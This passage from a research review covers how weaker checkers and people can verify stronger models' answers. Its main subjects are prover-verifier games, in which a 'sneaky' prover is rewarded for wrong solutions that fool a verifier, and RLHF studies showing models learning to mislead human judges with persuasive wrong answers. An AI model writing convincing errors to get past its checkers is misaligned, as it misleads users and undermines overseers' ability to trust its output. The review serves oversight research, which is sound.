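If there is no opponent, a system can at least let readers continue past the evidence it shows first. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) have a model rank all the available sentences, so that readers can stop once they have seen enough.

Alt and colleagues give the example of a false claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. Refuting it takes two sentences, one stating that the band Forevermore made the album and another stating that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. A model that ranks each sentence separately may put two versions of the first fact at the top, so they have the model choose each sentence based on those it has already chosen.

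They score a ranking by how much unnecessary reading it causes:

score = 1 / (*r* − *m* + 1)

Here *r* is the number of sentences someone must read, in order, before they have enough evidence, and *m* is the smallest number that could have been enough. If the *Telos* reader has to read three sentences when two would have been enough, the score is 1/2. GPT-4o averaged 0.75 when it chose sentences one at a time and 0.69 when it ranked them all at once. When choosing one at a time, it scored 0.94 on claims that needed one sentence but 0.51 on those that needed three or more, so the ranking is least reliable on claims where a reader has to combine several facts.

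Five computer science students then checked 100 claims. They could reveal ranked evidence one sentence at a time, while the other method gave them a fixed set of sentences that a model had selected.

| | Ranked evidence | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the 20-point difference comes from claims the students couldn't decide. If the fixed selection left out a necessary sentence, they couldn't get it, whereas with the ranking they could keep reading. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of ordering the sentences from the benefit of having access to the rest. It is also weak evidence of how other readers would do, because it had only five students, all from a technical background.

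With the fixed selection, the students rarely gave wrong verdicts. When evidence was missing, they usually said they couldn't decide instead of guessing. But they had seen no AI verdict or argument that might have persuaded them the evidence was complete.

Alt and colleagues used claims that could be judged from the available sentences, so students who kept reading could expect to find enough evidence. But someone checking a real AI answer may read the whole list without finding the decisive sentence, because the system never retrieved it.

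## Training strong models to write solutions that weaker models can check

Unlike entailment trees, lists of atomic claims and verified quotes, the prover-verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues designed at OpenAI lets the model write its rationale in any form. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. The prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The researchers wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check.

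OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems with known answers. It puts the prover's pretraining compute at about 1,000 times the verifier's.

### One round of the game

Each round has two phases, which use separate sets of problems:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher.
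2. The prover trains by trial and error against that verifier. Half the time it has a "helpful" role, and earns a reward for solutions that are right and score highly. The other half it has a "sneaky" role, and earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and score highly.

Both models then return to their starting state, but the verifier's next training set includes the prover's new solutions. Each new verifier trains on the wrong solutions that fooled earlier ones, so the prover has to find different wrong solutions to fool it. The grading software checks only the final answer, so a solution with a bad step and the right number counts as correct.

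In the theoretical version of the game, the prover's reward is r(*v*, *q*). Here *v* is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and *q* is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward has to meet two conditions:

- r(*v*₁, 1) > r(*v*₂, 0) for any two scores. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- r(*v*₁, 1) > r(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

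Under these conditions, a helpful prover can never gain by swapping a right answer for a more convincing wrong one.

The reward that worked best in practice doesn't guarantee this. It compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it fits the role. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if it fits the role and as a penalty if it doesn't. A correct solution from the helpful prover gets −1 if it scores below average, while an incorrect one that scores 0.2 above average gets −0.2.

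Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put fitting the role first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which would let a verifier score most solutions correctly by recognising the style, without learning much about correctness. Throughout that training, a very small classifier could easily tell the two roles' solutions apart.

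### What the theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a certain kind of equilibrium exactly when the scheme is complete and sound, meaning that the verifier accepts every right answer and no wrong one can pass. In this equilibrium, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring, chosen on the assumption that the prover will make the best possible response, and neither can then do better by changing. The proof assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution.

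The proof also assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium. This is a large assumption for a weak checker, because a small model may be unable to judge some solutions however long it trains. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge other gaps between the theorem and their experiment. Language models are partly random and can't represent every possible rule, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

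In the experiments, the game worked only over a range of verifier sizes. Training went similarly with verifiers that used from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were also hard to follow and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They didn't tune the training for each size, so the limits may not be exact.

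Within the range that worked, verifiers from later training rounds were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers purely to attack them, using three rewards. After the initial round, none of these provers beat a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still beat a verifier a thousandth of their size until round 4.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

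In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments of whether a solution was correct. They had 45 seconds per judgment and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They saw balanced numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting model, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a model trained only to get the right answer. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, as well as problems for which a model's solutions were all right or all wrong.

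After getting worse at judging the helpful prover's solutions in the early rounds, people became faster and more accurate. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. The finished prover was therefore no easier to check than the starting model, but it solved many more problems.

The evidence about the sneaky role is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. They identified a fairly high share of the wrong solutions at first and a smaller share in later rounds. But they judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue is the more likely alternative explanation for the decline, since practice would presumably have made people better at spotting errors.

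GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the wrong solutions support the same conclusion. The average rating rose over the training rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. More of each solution was sound, so a reader who sampled only a few lines was less likely to find the error, but a strong model that checked every part could still find it.

These people were weak overseers mainly because of the time limit. Most adults could solve a grade-school problem with a few minutes and a pencil, so the test measures how quickly people can follow a solution, but not whether they can check solutions to problems they couldn't solve themselves.

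### The legibility tax

The model trained only for correctness was the most accurate and the hardest to check. Its solutions grew longer and often solved the same problem in several ways. Late in training, they were mostly unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimized ones. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a checker is needed most.

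Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the tax at about 20 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on the problems | How well people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest | Well |
| Trained for correctness alone | About 80% | Worst |
| Trained with the game, helpful role | About 60% | As well as the starting model |

OpenAI says the game yields half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. If so, Kim and Lee's figures would put the starting model's accuracy at about 40%.

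Making solutions checkable may reduce accuracy less than these results suggest. Kirchner and colleagues used the same text as the model's working and its explanation, so training it to be clear also limited how it could reason. One model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. The researchers could also have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when.

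Later work suggests that a model can sometimes learn to show its reasoning without losing accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks. They removed the answer from the model's reasoning and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out from what remained, once with the question and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Rewarding only right answers reduced sufficiency on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that affected the model's answer improved both, and accuracy matched that of training on right answers alone.

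However, reasoning can be sufficient without being sound. Reasoning that clearly points to a wrong answer still counts as sufficient, and Yu and colleagues note that reasoning with missing steps can too. They also did not include an adversary trying to fool the checker. Their result shows that a model can spell out how it reaches an answer without losing accuracy, but not that a checker could tell whether the answer is right.

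Existing models seem to show a loose trade-off between accuracy and writing reasoning that weaker models can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models. They gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded whether they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to help the weak ones less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th of the 12 for helping weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first with 70% accuracy, so a fairly strong model can also write useful reasoning. The models differ in many ways besides accuracy, and the study doesn't show that training for accuracy caused the difference.

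### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites each finished solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar approach.

The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it is rewarded for convincing solutions that keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it is rewarded for convincing solutions with a wrong answer, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when the translator is faithful and the scheme is complete and sound, a result similar to the original theorem. Their definition of completeness requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions, whereas the original required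 the prover to solve every problem.

The experiment used small open models, with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as solver and translator and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as verifier. After two rounds, the models were tested on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

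The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was almost certain to match the solver's. The experiment would have been more informative if it had measured how well anyone could check the translations. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first. They left human tests for later work.

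The 22.3% is also a weak comparison, since the ordinary game reduced accuracy far less in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee suggest that their prover may have performed worse because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. If so, letting one model think privately and then write an explanation might prevent much of the accuracy loss without a separate translator.

A more serious problem arises when the solver is wrong. The translator must keep the wrong answer, and in the theoretical game it gets a higher reward for making that answer convincing. Kim and Lee acknowledge that both roles are then trying to trick the verifier. In the experiment, they reversed the reward in these cases, so a translation lost points for scoring above the average of its group of four. But they also took 2 points from any translation that scored at or below that average. Above-average translations always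 lost less than 2 points, so the rule still favoured more convincing versions of a wrong answer.

### Wrong answers that grow more convincing

The game deliberately produces convincing wrong answers to train the verifier, but ordinary training can also produce them by accident. Developers often train a model on human ratings, usually by building a second model that predicts which answers people will approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers.

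They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the long QuALITY passages. One version learned from ratings of arguments about such passages, and another from general preference data for chatbots. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, using its supporting argument and the passage. For programming problems, they imitated how people check code by rewarding programs that passed two simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program.

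| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the models were barely more accurate. With the model trained on ratings of arguments, people did worse than guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they weren't simply putting in less effort.

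When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that training for correctness made solutions harder to check, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compared rewarding correctness with rewarding approval, while Kirchner and colleagues compared solutions before and after long training for correctness. Rewarding correctness doesn't encourage misleading the checker, but it also doesn't encourage clear writing.

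Rewarding the prover for being convincing carries the same risk as training on ratings. The game is meant to control this risk by using known answers, so that the helpful prover can't get much reward for a convincing error, and by regularly retraining the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tested a version that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. Retraining still made the verifier harder to fool, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. That result comes from the same flawed pilot as the evidence on the sneaky role.

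### From calculations to facts

In one of OpenAI's sample problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A clear solution gives Shawna's age as 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 5 × 9 = 45. The problem supplies every premise, and a checker can redo both steps. If the prover changes a number, the checker can find the error in the written solution.

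Suppose the prover writes that Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. The sentence is as clear as it would be with the correct year, 1911. A verifier that doesn't know the date and can't look it up has no basis for scoring the two versions differently. If both appear equally often in training, the best it can do is give each a 50% chance of being right. More rounds of the game or a clearer explanation can't change that.

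Zhang and colleagues include this limit in their model of a human reviewer questioning an AI. The reviewer can ask for a computation only if they can check the result, so which questions are useful depends on what the reviewer already knows.

A trained verifier might still score well by recognising the style in which false claims tend to be written, as the verifiers in the game could when the two roles wrote in different styles. That would be a poor basis for trust, because a prover can change its style without changing the claims it makes.

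The training also requires questions with known answers. Many factual questions have them, including the quiz and Wikipedia questions in public datasets, so a developer could run the game on these. But oversight is meant to check answers that nobody has already checked. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing learned on questions with known answers will carry over to others, but they trained on only one kind of mathematics and didn't test this.

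Roytburg and colleagues give some reason to doubt that checkability carries over from mathematics to facts. For traces full of mathematical or logical steps, how much a trace helped weaker models finish a problem predicted how well weak monitors could check it. The link was weaker for traces that relied on facts.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth et al., 2025) adapts the game to factual questions by giving the verifier a source. The verifier is the model that answers the question. It sees the question and a retrieved document, but one of two provers may have hidden about 60% of the text. The helpful prover hides the parts that matter least to the right answer, and the adversarial prover hides parts to cause a wrong answer. The model isn't told which prover, if either, edited the document. It learns to answer when the document contains the evidence, and to give either the right answer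 or no answer when the adversarial prover has removed it.

The table compares this training with ordinary fine-tuning. The results are averages over three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The last two columns cover only questions the model got right with the full text.

| Questions | Training | Right with the full text | Right with helpful edits | No wrong answer with adversarial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
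| SQuAD2.0 (one passage) | Ordinary | 78% | 99% | 82% |
| | Game | 77% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | Ordinary | 83% | 99% | 26% |
| | Game | 85% | 92% | 91% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | Ordinary | 60% | 98% | 93% |
| | Game | 61% | 100% | 90% |

The gain on HotpotQA is large, with little or no loss of accuracy on the full text. Unlike SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no examples of questions it should decline to answer. On TriviaQA, where the ordinary model already resisted most of the edits, the game didn't help.

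This is probably the closest existing match to the problem of omitted evidence, because the model learns to detect when the text it is given doesn't settle the question. But the adversary could only hide text, not write false text. Deiseroth and colleagues state that the model will treat any misinformation in the documents as proof. They also didn't train a strong model to write explanations, or test whether people could check the answers.

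*MARCH* (2026) describes another system that trains several models together on factual answers. A solver answers from retrieved documents, a second model splits the answer into atomic claims, and a checker compares each claim with the documents without seeing the original answer. The system substantially reduced unsupported statements. But the three models cooperate, so the results don't show how well the checker would resist a model trying to fool it.

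Without a source, the verifier has to rely on its training. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used existing models as prover and verifier without training them for these roles. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or question the weakest claim, and the exchange can last up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changes it.

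On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The pair marked 77% of the answers as reliable. Accuracy was 84.2% on those answers and about 30 percentage points lower on the rest. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked only 43% of the answers as reliable, but 97.6% of those were right.

These provers were trained to answer correctly, so the figures measure how well a weaker model can tell honest mistakes from right answers. Even that ability depended on the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions, some pairs' accepted answers were only as accurate as their rejected ones, or less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the subject knowledge to question the prover usefully.

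## Rewriting explanations into clearer steps

Training a model to write checkable solutions is expensive and can make it less accurate. A cheaper option is to keep the model's answer and rewrite its explanation in clearer steps. This can help only if checkers miss errors because the text is hard to follow, rather than because they lack the knowledge to recognise them.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 125 undergraduates. The students checked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Most of the solutions contained one planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a number that didn't match the problem.

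One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each student saw solutions in only one of four formats:

- Plain text gives the steps as consecutive paragraphs.
- Interactive text shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving forwards and back.
- Pseudo-code turns each step into a line that sets a variable, such as the width in feet, and a panel keeps track of the values.
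- A graph puts each quantity in a box and draws lines between boxes to show how one leads to the next.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the facts, steps and calculations in each solution. Another language model then produced all four versions from the same labels, so all four contained the same planted error.

| Format | Right verdict | Faulty step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
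| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on verdicts and naming the faulty step. The differences among the three, and the differences in time, could be due to chance. The paper also mistakenly reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which three different sets of data would almost never produce.

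The comparison also involves more than layout. The interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, listed the problem's key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. A student looking for a miscopied number could check it against the list, which the plain-text group didn't have.

### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues used this split because they wanted to include all nine types of error and feared that adding eight more correct solutions for balance would tire the students.

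Because 90% of the solutions were wrong, a format can raise accuracy just by making people more suspicious. If it made them 10 percentage points more likely to reject any solution, right or wrong, accuracy would rise by 8 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). The actual gains over plain text were 7 to 12 points.

Suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because it doesn't help people name the faulty step, and the gains on that task were larger, at 13 to 19 points. The graph must also have helped people catch errors. The plain-text group caught at most 82% of the wrong solutions, and that assumes everyone in it misjudged the correct one. The graph group caught at least 84%, however it judged the correct one.

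The study provides little evidence about false rejections. It had about 31 students per format and one correct solution each, too few to reliably detect even a sizable increase.

The students were also not weak overseers in the usual sense. All had taken a mathematics course beyond high school, so they could have solved the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues reply that checking is a different skill from solving, as in code review. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a graph would help people who couldn't solve the problem.

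### A balanced score for explanations

Zhu and colleagues designed a measure that suspicion alone can't raise. A rater first judges an answer without its explanation, then a rater judges it with the explanation. This sorts the answers into four cells, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was correct. The verifiability score is the average, over the four cells, of the share of answers judged correctly with the explanation:

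score = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

| Answer | First judgment | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 80 (100%) |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 5 | 1 (20%) |

The score is (100 + 80 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 60%. The explanations raised overall accuracy from 85% to 91%, but the rater caught only three of the ten wrong answers with explanations, compared with five without them.

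A rater who accepts everything scores 50%, and so does one who ignores the explanation and repeats the first judgment. The drawback of the equal weights is that if a model makes few mistakes, half of its score depends on those few answers.

Most of the raters were small language models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They could reason briefly before the first judgment but had to give the second one immediately. Zhu and colleagues chose this combination because its ratings best matched those of a group of students.

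### Numbered steps

Zhu and colleagues had a small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, rewrite explanations as numbered steps, each with a single calculation, factual claim or deduction. The model had to spell out any step the original skipped, without changing the answer. The table shows how this and two other kinds of rewriting changed the score, in percentage points. MATH500 has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has academic multiple-choice questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that tend to draw confident wrong answers.

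| Answers from | Rewriting | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Numbered steps | +1.2 | −4.7 | +3.7 | +2.2 |
| | Compared with other answers | +4.0 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| | Claims checked by Claude | – | – | +8.6 | +6.9 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | Numbered steps | −1.0 | −3.0 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| | Compared with other answers | +2.4 | +4.8 | 0.0 | −6.9 |
| | Claims checked by Claude | – | – | +6.6 | +3.8 |
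| OLMo 2 7B | Numbered steps | +3.0 | −1.7 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| | Compared with other answers | +6.1 | +8.3 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| | Claims checked by Claude | – | – | +4.5 | +2.6 |

Numbered steps had small and inconsistent effects. On GSM8K, they lowered the score for all three models. The largest losses were on wrong answers that the rater had first accepted. The share of these that were caught fell by 6 to 18 points. This may be because a model told to fill in skipped steps can make a bad argument look complete.

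Rewriting explanations in a more formal or a simpler style didn't help consistently either, and neither did adding cautious wording to the answers the models were least sure of. Hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only those, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

Comparing an answer with other attempts at the same question helped in mathematics. The rewriting model saw several of these attempts and marked the places where they disagreed as doubtful, which gave the rater information that wasn't in the original explanation. The same method had mixed results on factual questions and sometimes did harm.

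### Accurate models with convincing mistakes

More accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores. On MMLU, OLMo 2 7B answered 56% of questions correctly and had a verifiability score of 65%, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 83% correctly and had a verifiability score of 56%. When raters had first accepted a wrong answer, the model's explanation led them to reject it 48% of the time for OLMo and 5% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.

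Part of this difference may arise because a more accurate model mostly fails on hard questions, where a rater would struggle with any explanation. Some of the scores also depend on very few answers. DeepSeek-V3 got only about three of the 200 MATH500 questions wrong, and the score divides those between two cells. Llama 4 Maverick is one exception to the trend. It was 90% accurate on MATH500 and had the highest score of the seven models, at 83%.

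Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu and OLMo through their training. One stage was preference training, which used pairs of answers to teach each model to produce more answers like the preferred one. After this stage, Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66% to 82%. But of the wrong answers that raters initially accepted, the share they caught after reading the explanation fell from 72% to 60%.

Across both models and four question sets, raters did worse after preference training in 14 of 16 comparisons involving wrong answers and better in 14 of 16 involving right answers. The training seems to have made explanations more persuasive whether or not the answer was right. Each model's overall score rose on three of the four sets because the gains on right answers outweighed the losses on wrong ones, but the losses matter more for oversight. Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval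 and found a similar effect when people judged the answers.

### Marking the false claims

On factual questions, the only rewriting method that consistently helped used a stronger model as a fact-checker. Tulu listed the claims in an explanation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Tulu then rewrote the explanation with a visible note after each claim that Claude had not judged correct.

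This raised the score by 2.6 to 8.6 points. The largest improvement was on wrong MMLU answers from Llama that raters had first accepted. Raters caught 29% of these with the original explanations and 51% with Claude's notes.

This is probably because readers who don't know the right fact, such as the year Marie Curie won her chemistry prize, can't detect a wrong one from clearer wording but can from a note that points out the error.

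But a weak overseer who relies on that note is trusting Claude. The explanations came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a much stronger checker was available. If the supervised model is the strongest one, no stronger checker is available. A different model of similar strength might catch some errors, but it may make the same factual errors, and the overseer couldn't settle a disagreement between the two. An outside source would be easier to trust, but Claude's instructions gave it only the question, the explanation and the claim.

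Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the simplest alternative, showing the rater Claude's own answer to the question. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the notes on separate claims help beyond giving the rater a better-informed model's opinion.

### Nineteen students

The study's only human test used 40 answers to MATH500 problems, half of them wrong. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test each judged eight answers with explanations and eight without. They couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator.

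The students were right 80.9% of the time with explanations and 83.6% without. Each figure comes from 152 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be due to chance. Explanations seem to have added little for students who could already work out whether an answer was right.

The models' results support this interpretation, because explanations mostly helped when the models hadn't reasoned through the question themselves. Explanations raised their accuracy from 55% to 85% when they had to answer immediately, but only from 85% to 91% when they could reason first.

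The students' judgments are also the evidence that model raters can stand in for people. With explanations, the models agreed moderately with the students (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this result covers only mathematics. No people judged the factual answers or any of the rewritten explanations, so the results on rewriting may not hold for human readers.

### Why the two studies disagree

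Zhou and colleagues' finding that presentation helped doesn't directly contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that it didn't, because the two studies changed different things for different readers. Colours or a step-by-step display can direct a person's limited attention to the right place, but a language model reads the whole text at once and never sees the colours. Numbering the steps is also a much smaller change than adding a list of key numbers and a graph.

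The two studies also involved different kinds of errors. In the interface study, the researchers planted an error in an identifiable step and kept it the same in every format. In the other study, the models made their own mistakes. Some may have come from misunderstanding the question, and the rewriting could hide them.

The scoring probably explains some of the remaining gap, since checkers who reject more solutions of every kind score higher when 90% of solutions are wrong, but not when right and wrong solutions count equally.

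I think layout helps people find errors they could recognise if they looked at them. Neither study gives much reason to expect it to help with a false claim when the reader doesn't already know it's false.

### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues tested whether checkers could name the flaw in long solutions. Practising clinicians judging alone did surprisingly badly on medical answers that a model had got wrong. Of 160 flawed answers, they rejected about 71 (44.4%) and named the right error in about 55 (34.4%), so about 16 rejections were for some other reason.

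The table shows how often the best model and the human experts named the actual flaw. The models date from 2025 and include OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed medical answers | 80% | 34% |
| Flawed arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Flawed arguments that still reached the right verdict on the program | 40% | 26% |

The last row shows how much checkers rely on a wrong conclusion to notice that something is wrong. When the conclusion was right, both models and programmers often missed the bad reasoning. The experts also disagreed about what the flaw was, so some of these cases may be ambiguous.

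Another of the datasets has step-by-step solutions to graduate-level science questions, with flawed versions written by experts. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When o3 also had a correct solution to compare, it identified the first error in 79%. The steps were already laid out in both cases, so the improvement presumably came from the extra information. o3's answer still differed from the expert's in the other 21%, which suggests that "the first error" isn't always well defined.

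### Finding errors in long reasoning

The solutions in these studies were shorter than the reasoning current models produce, which can run to more than a hundred steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that combines a visual display with automatic checks. It splits the reasoning into sentences and links each conclusion to its premises. It then searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses the solver Z3 to check whether conclusions follow from their premises.

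In ReasonDiag's example, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction is valid, so only the search can show that the launch was in 1990. ReasonDiag marks the date in red and draws an arc to every later step that depends on it, so the user can trace a wrong answer back to its source.

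In a test on 13 pieces of reasoning, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, compared with 43% for GPT-5. Nearly half of the false alarms occurred because ReasonDiag had wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that relied on it. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a user can dismiss them by looking at the evidence, whereas a missed error could be anywhere in the text. This assumes the user can tell a false alarm from a real error.

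Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and gave it an average rating of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how accurate these people were or compare them with people reading plain text, so the ratings don't show that the display works. Chen and colleagues did observe that participants could diagnose a plain factual error immediately when they saw the evidence against it. Subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject, even after the system had pointed to the faulty step.

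One participant, a doctoral student in machine learning, found a clue in the model's wording on a question about a baseball player's 1977 statistics. The model first gave some figures with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then later repeated them as established facts without finding new evidence. A tidy rewrite could easily remove that early doubt. As of March 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all showed users summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the original text.

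## What output formats cost in accuracy

A format can restrict a model's syntax or the kind of argument it gives. A syntax restriction might require JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field so that software can read it. An argument restriction might require the model to state every premise and take only small steps. A format can impose either restriction alone, since a JSON field can hold a vague paragraph and a careful argument can be written in ordinary prose. A checker mostly needs the careful argument, but nearly all the measurements of lost accuracy concern syntax.

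### The format tax

Research on how output formats affect accuracy largely starts with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with JSON and two similar notations. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, asking for JSON with specified fields cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy barely fell. Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 87% to 23%, but software couldn't parse 60% of its JSON answers, so broken syntax may explain most of that drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no syntax errors, so its drop needs another explanation.

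The order of the fields can also affect accuracy. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field when a setting forced it to write valid JSON, so it answered before writing out any reasoning. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, the same setting sometimes raised accuracy, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

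*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports a broader test with ten models and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. It measures the format tax as performance in free text minus performance in the required format.

Six of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. On three reasoning benchmarks, asking for a format lowered these models' accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points on average. When software also enforced the format, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 8.7 points. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and four showed a significant gain.

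The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models. The first figure in each cell is the change in percentage points when the prompt only asked for the format, and the second is the change when software also enforced it.

| Format | Graduate science (52.0% in free text) | Competition mathematics (84.4%) | Logic puzzles (64.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
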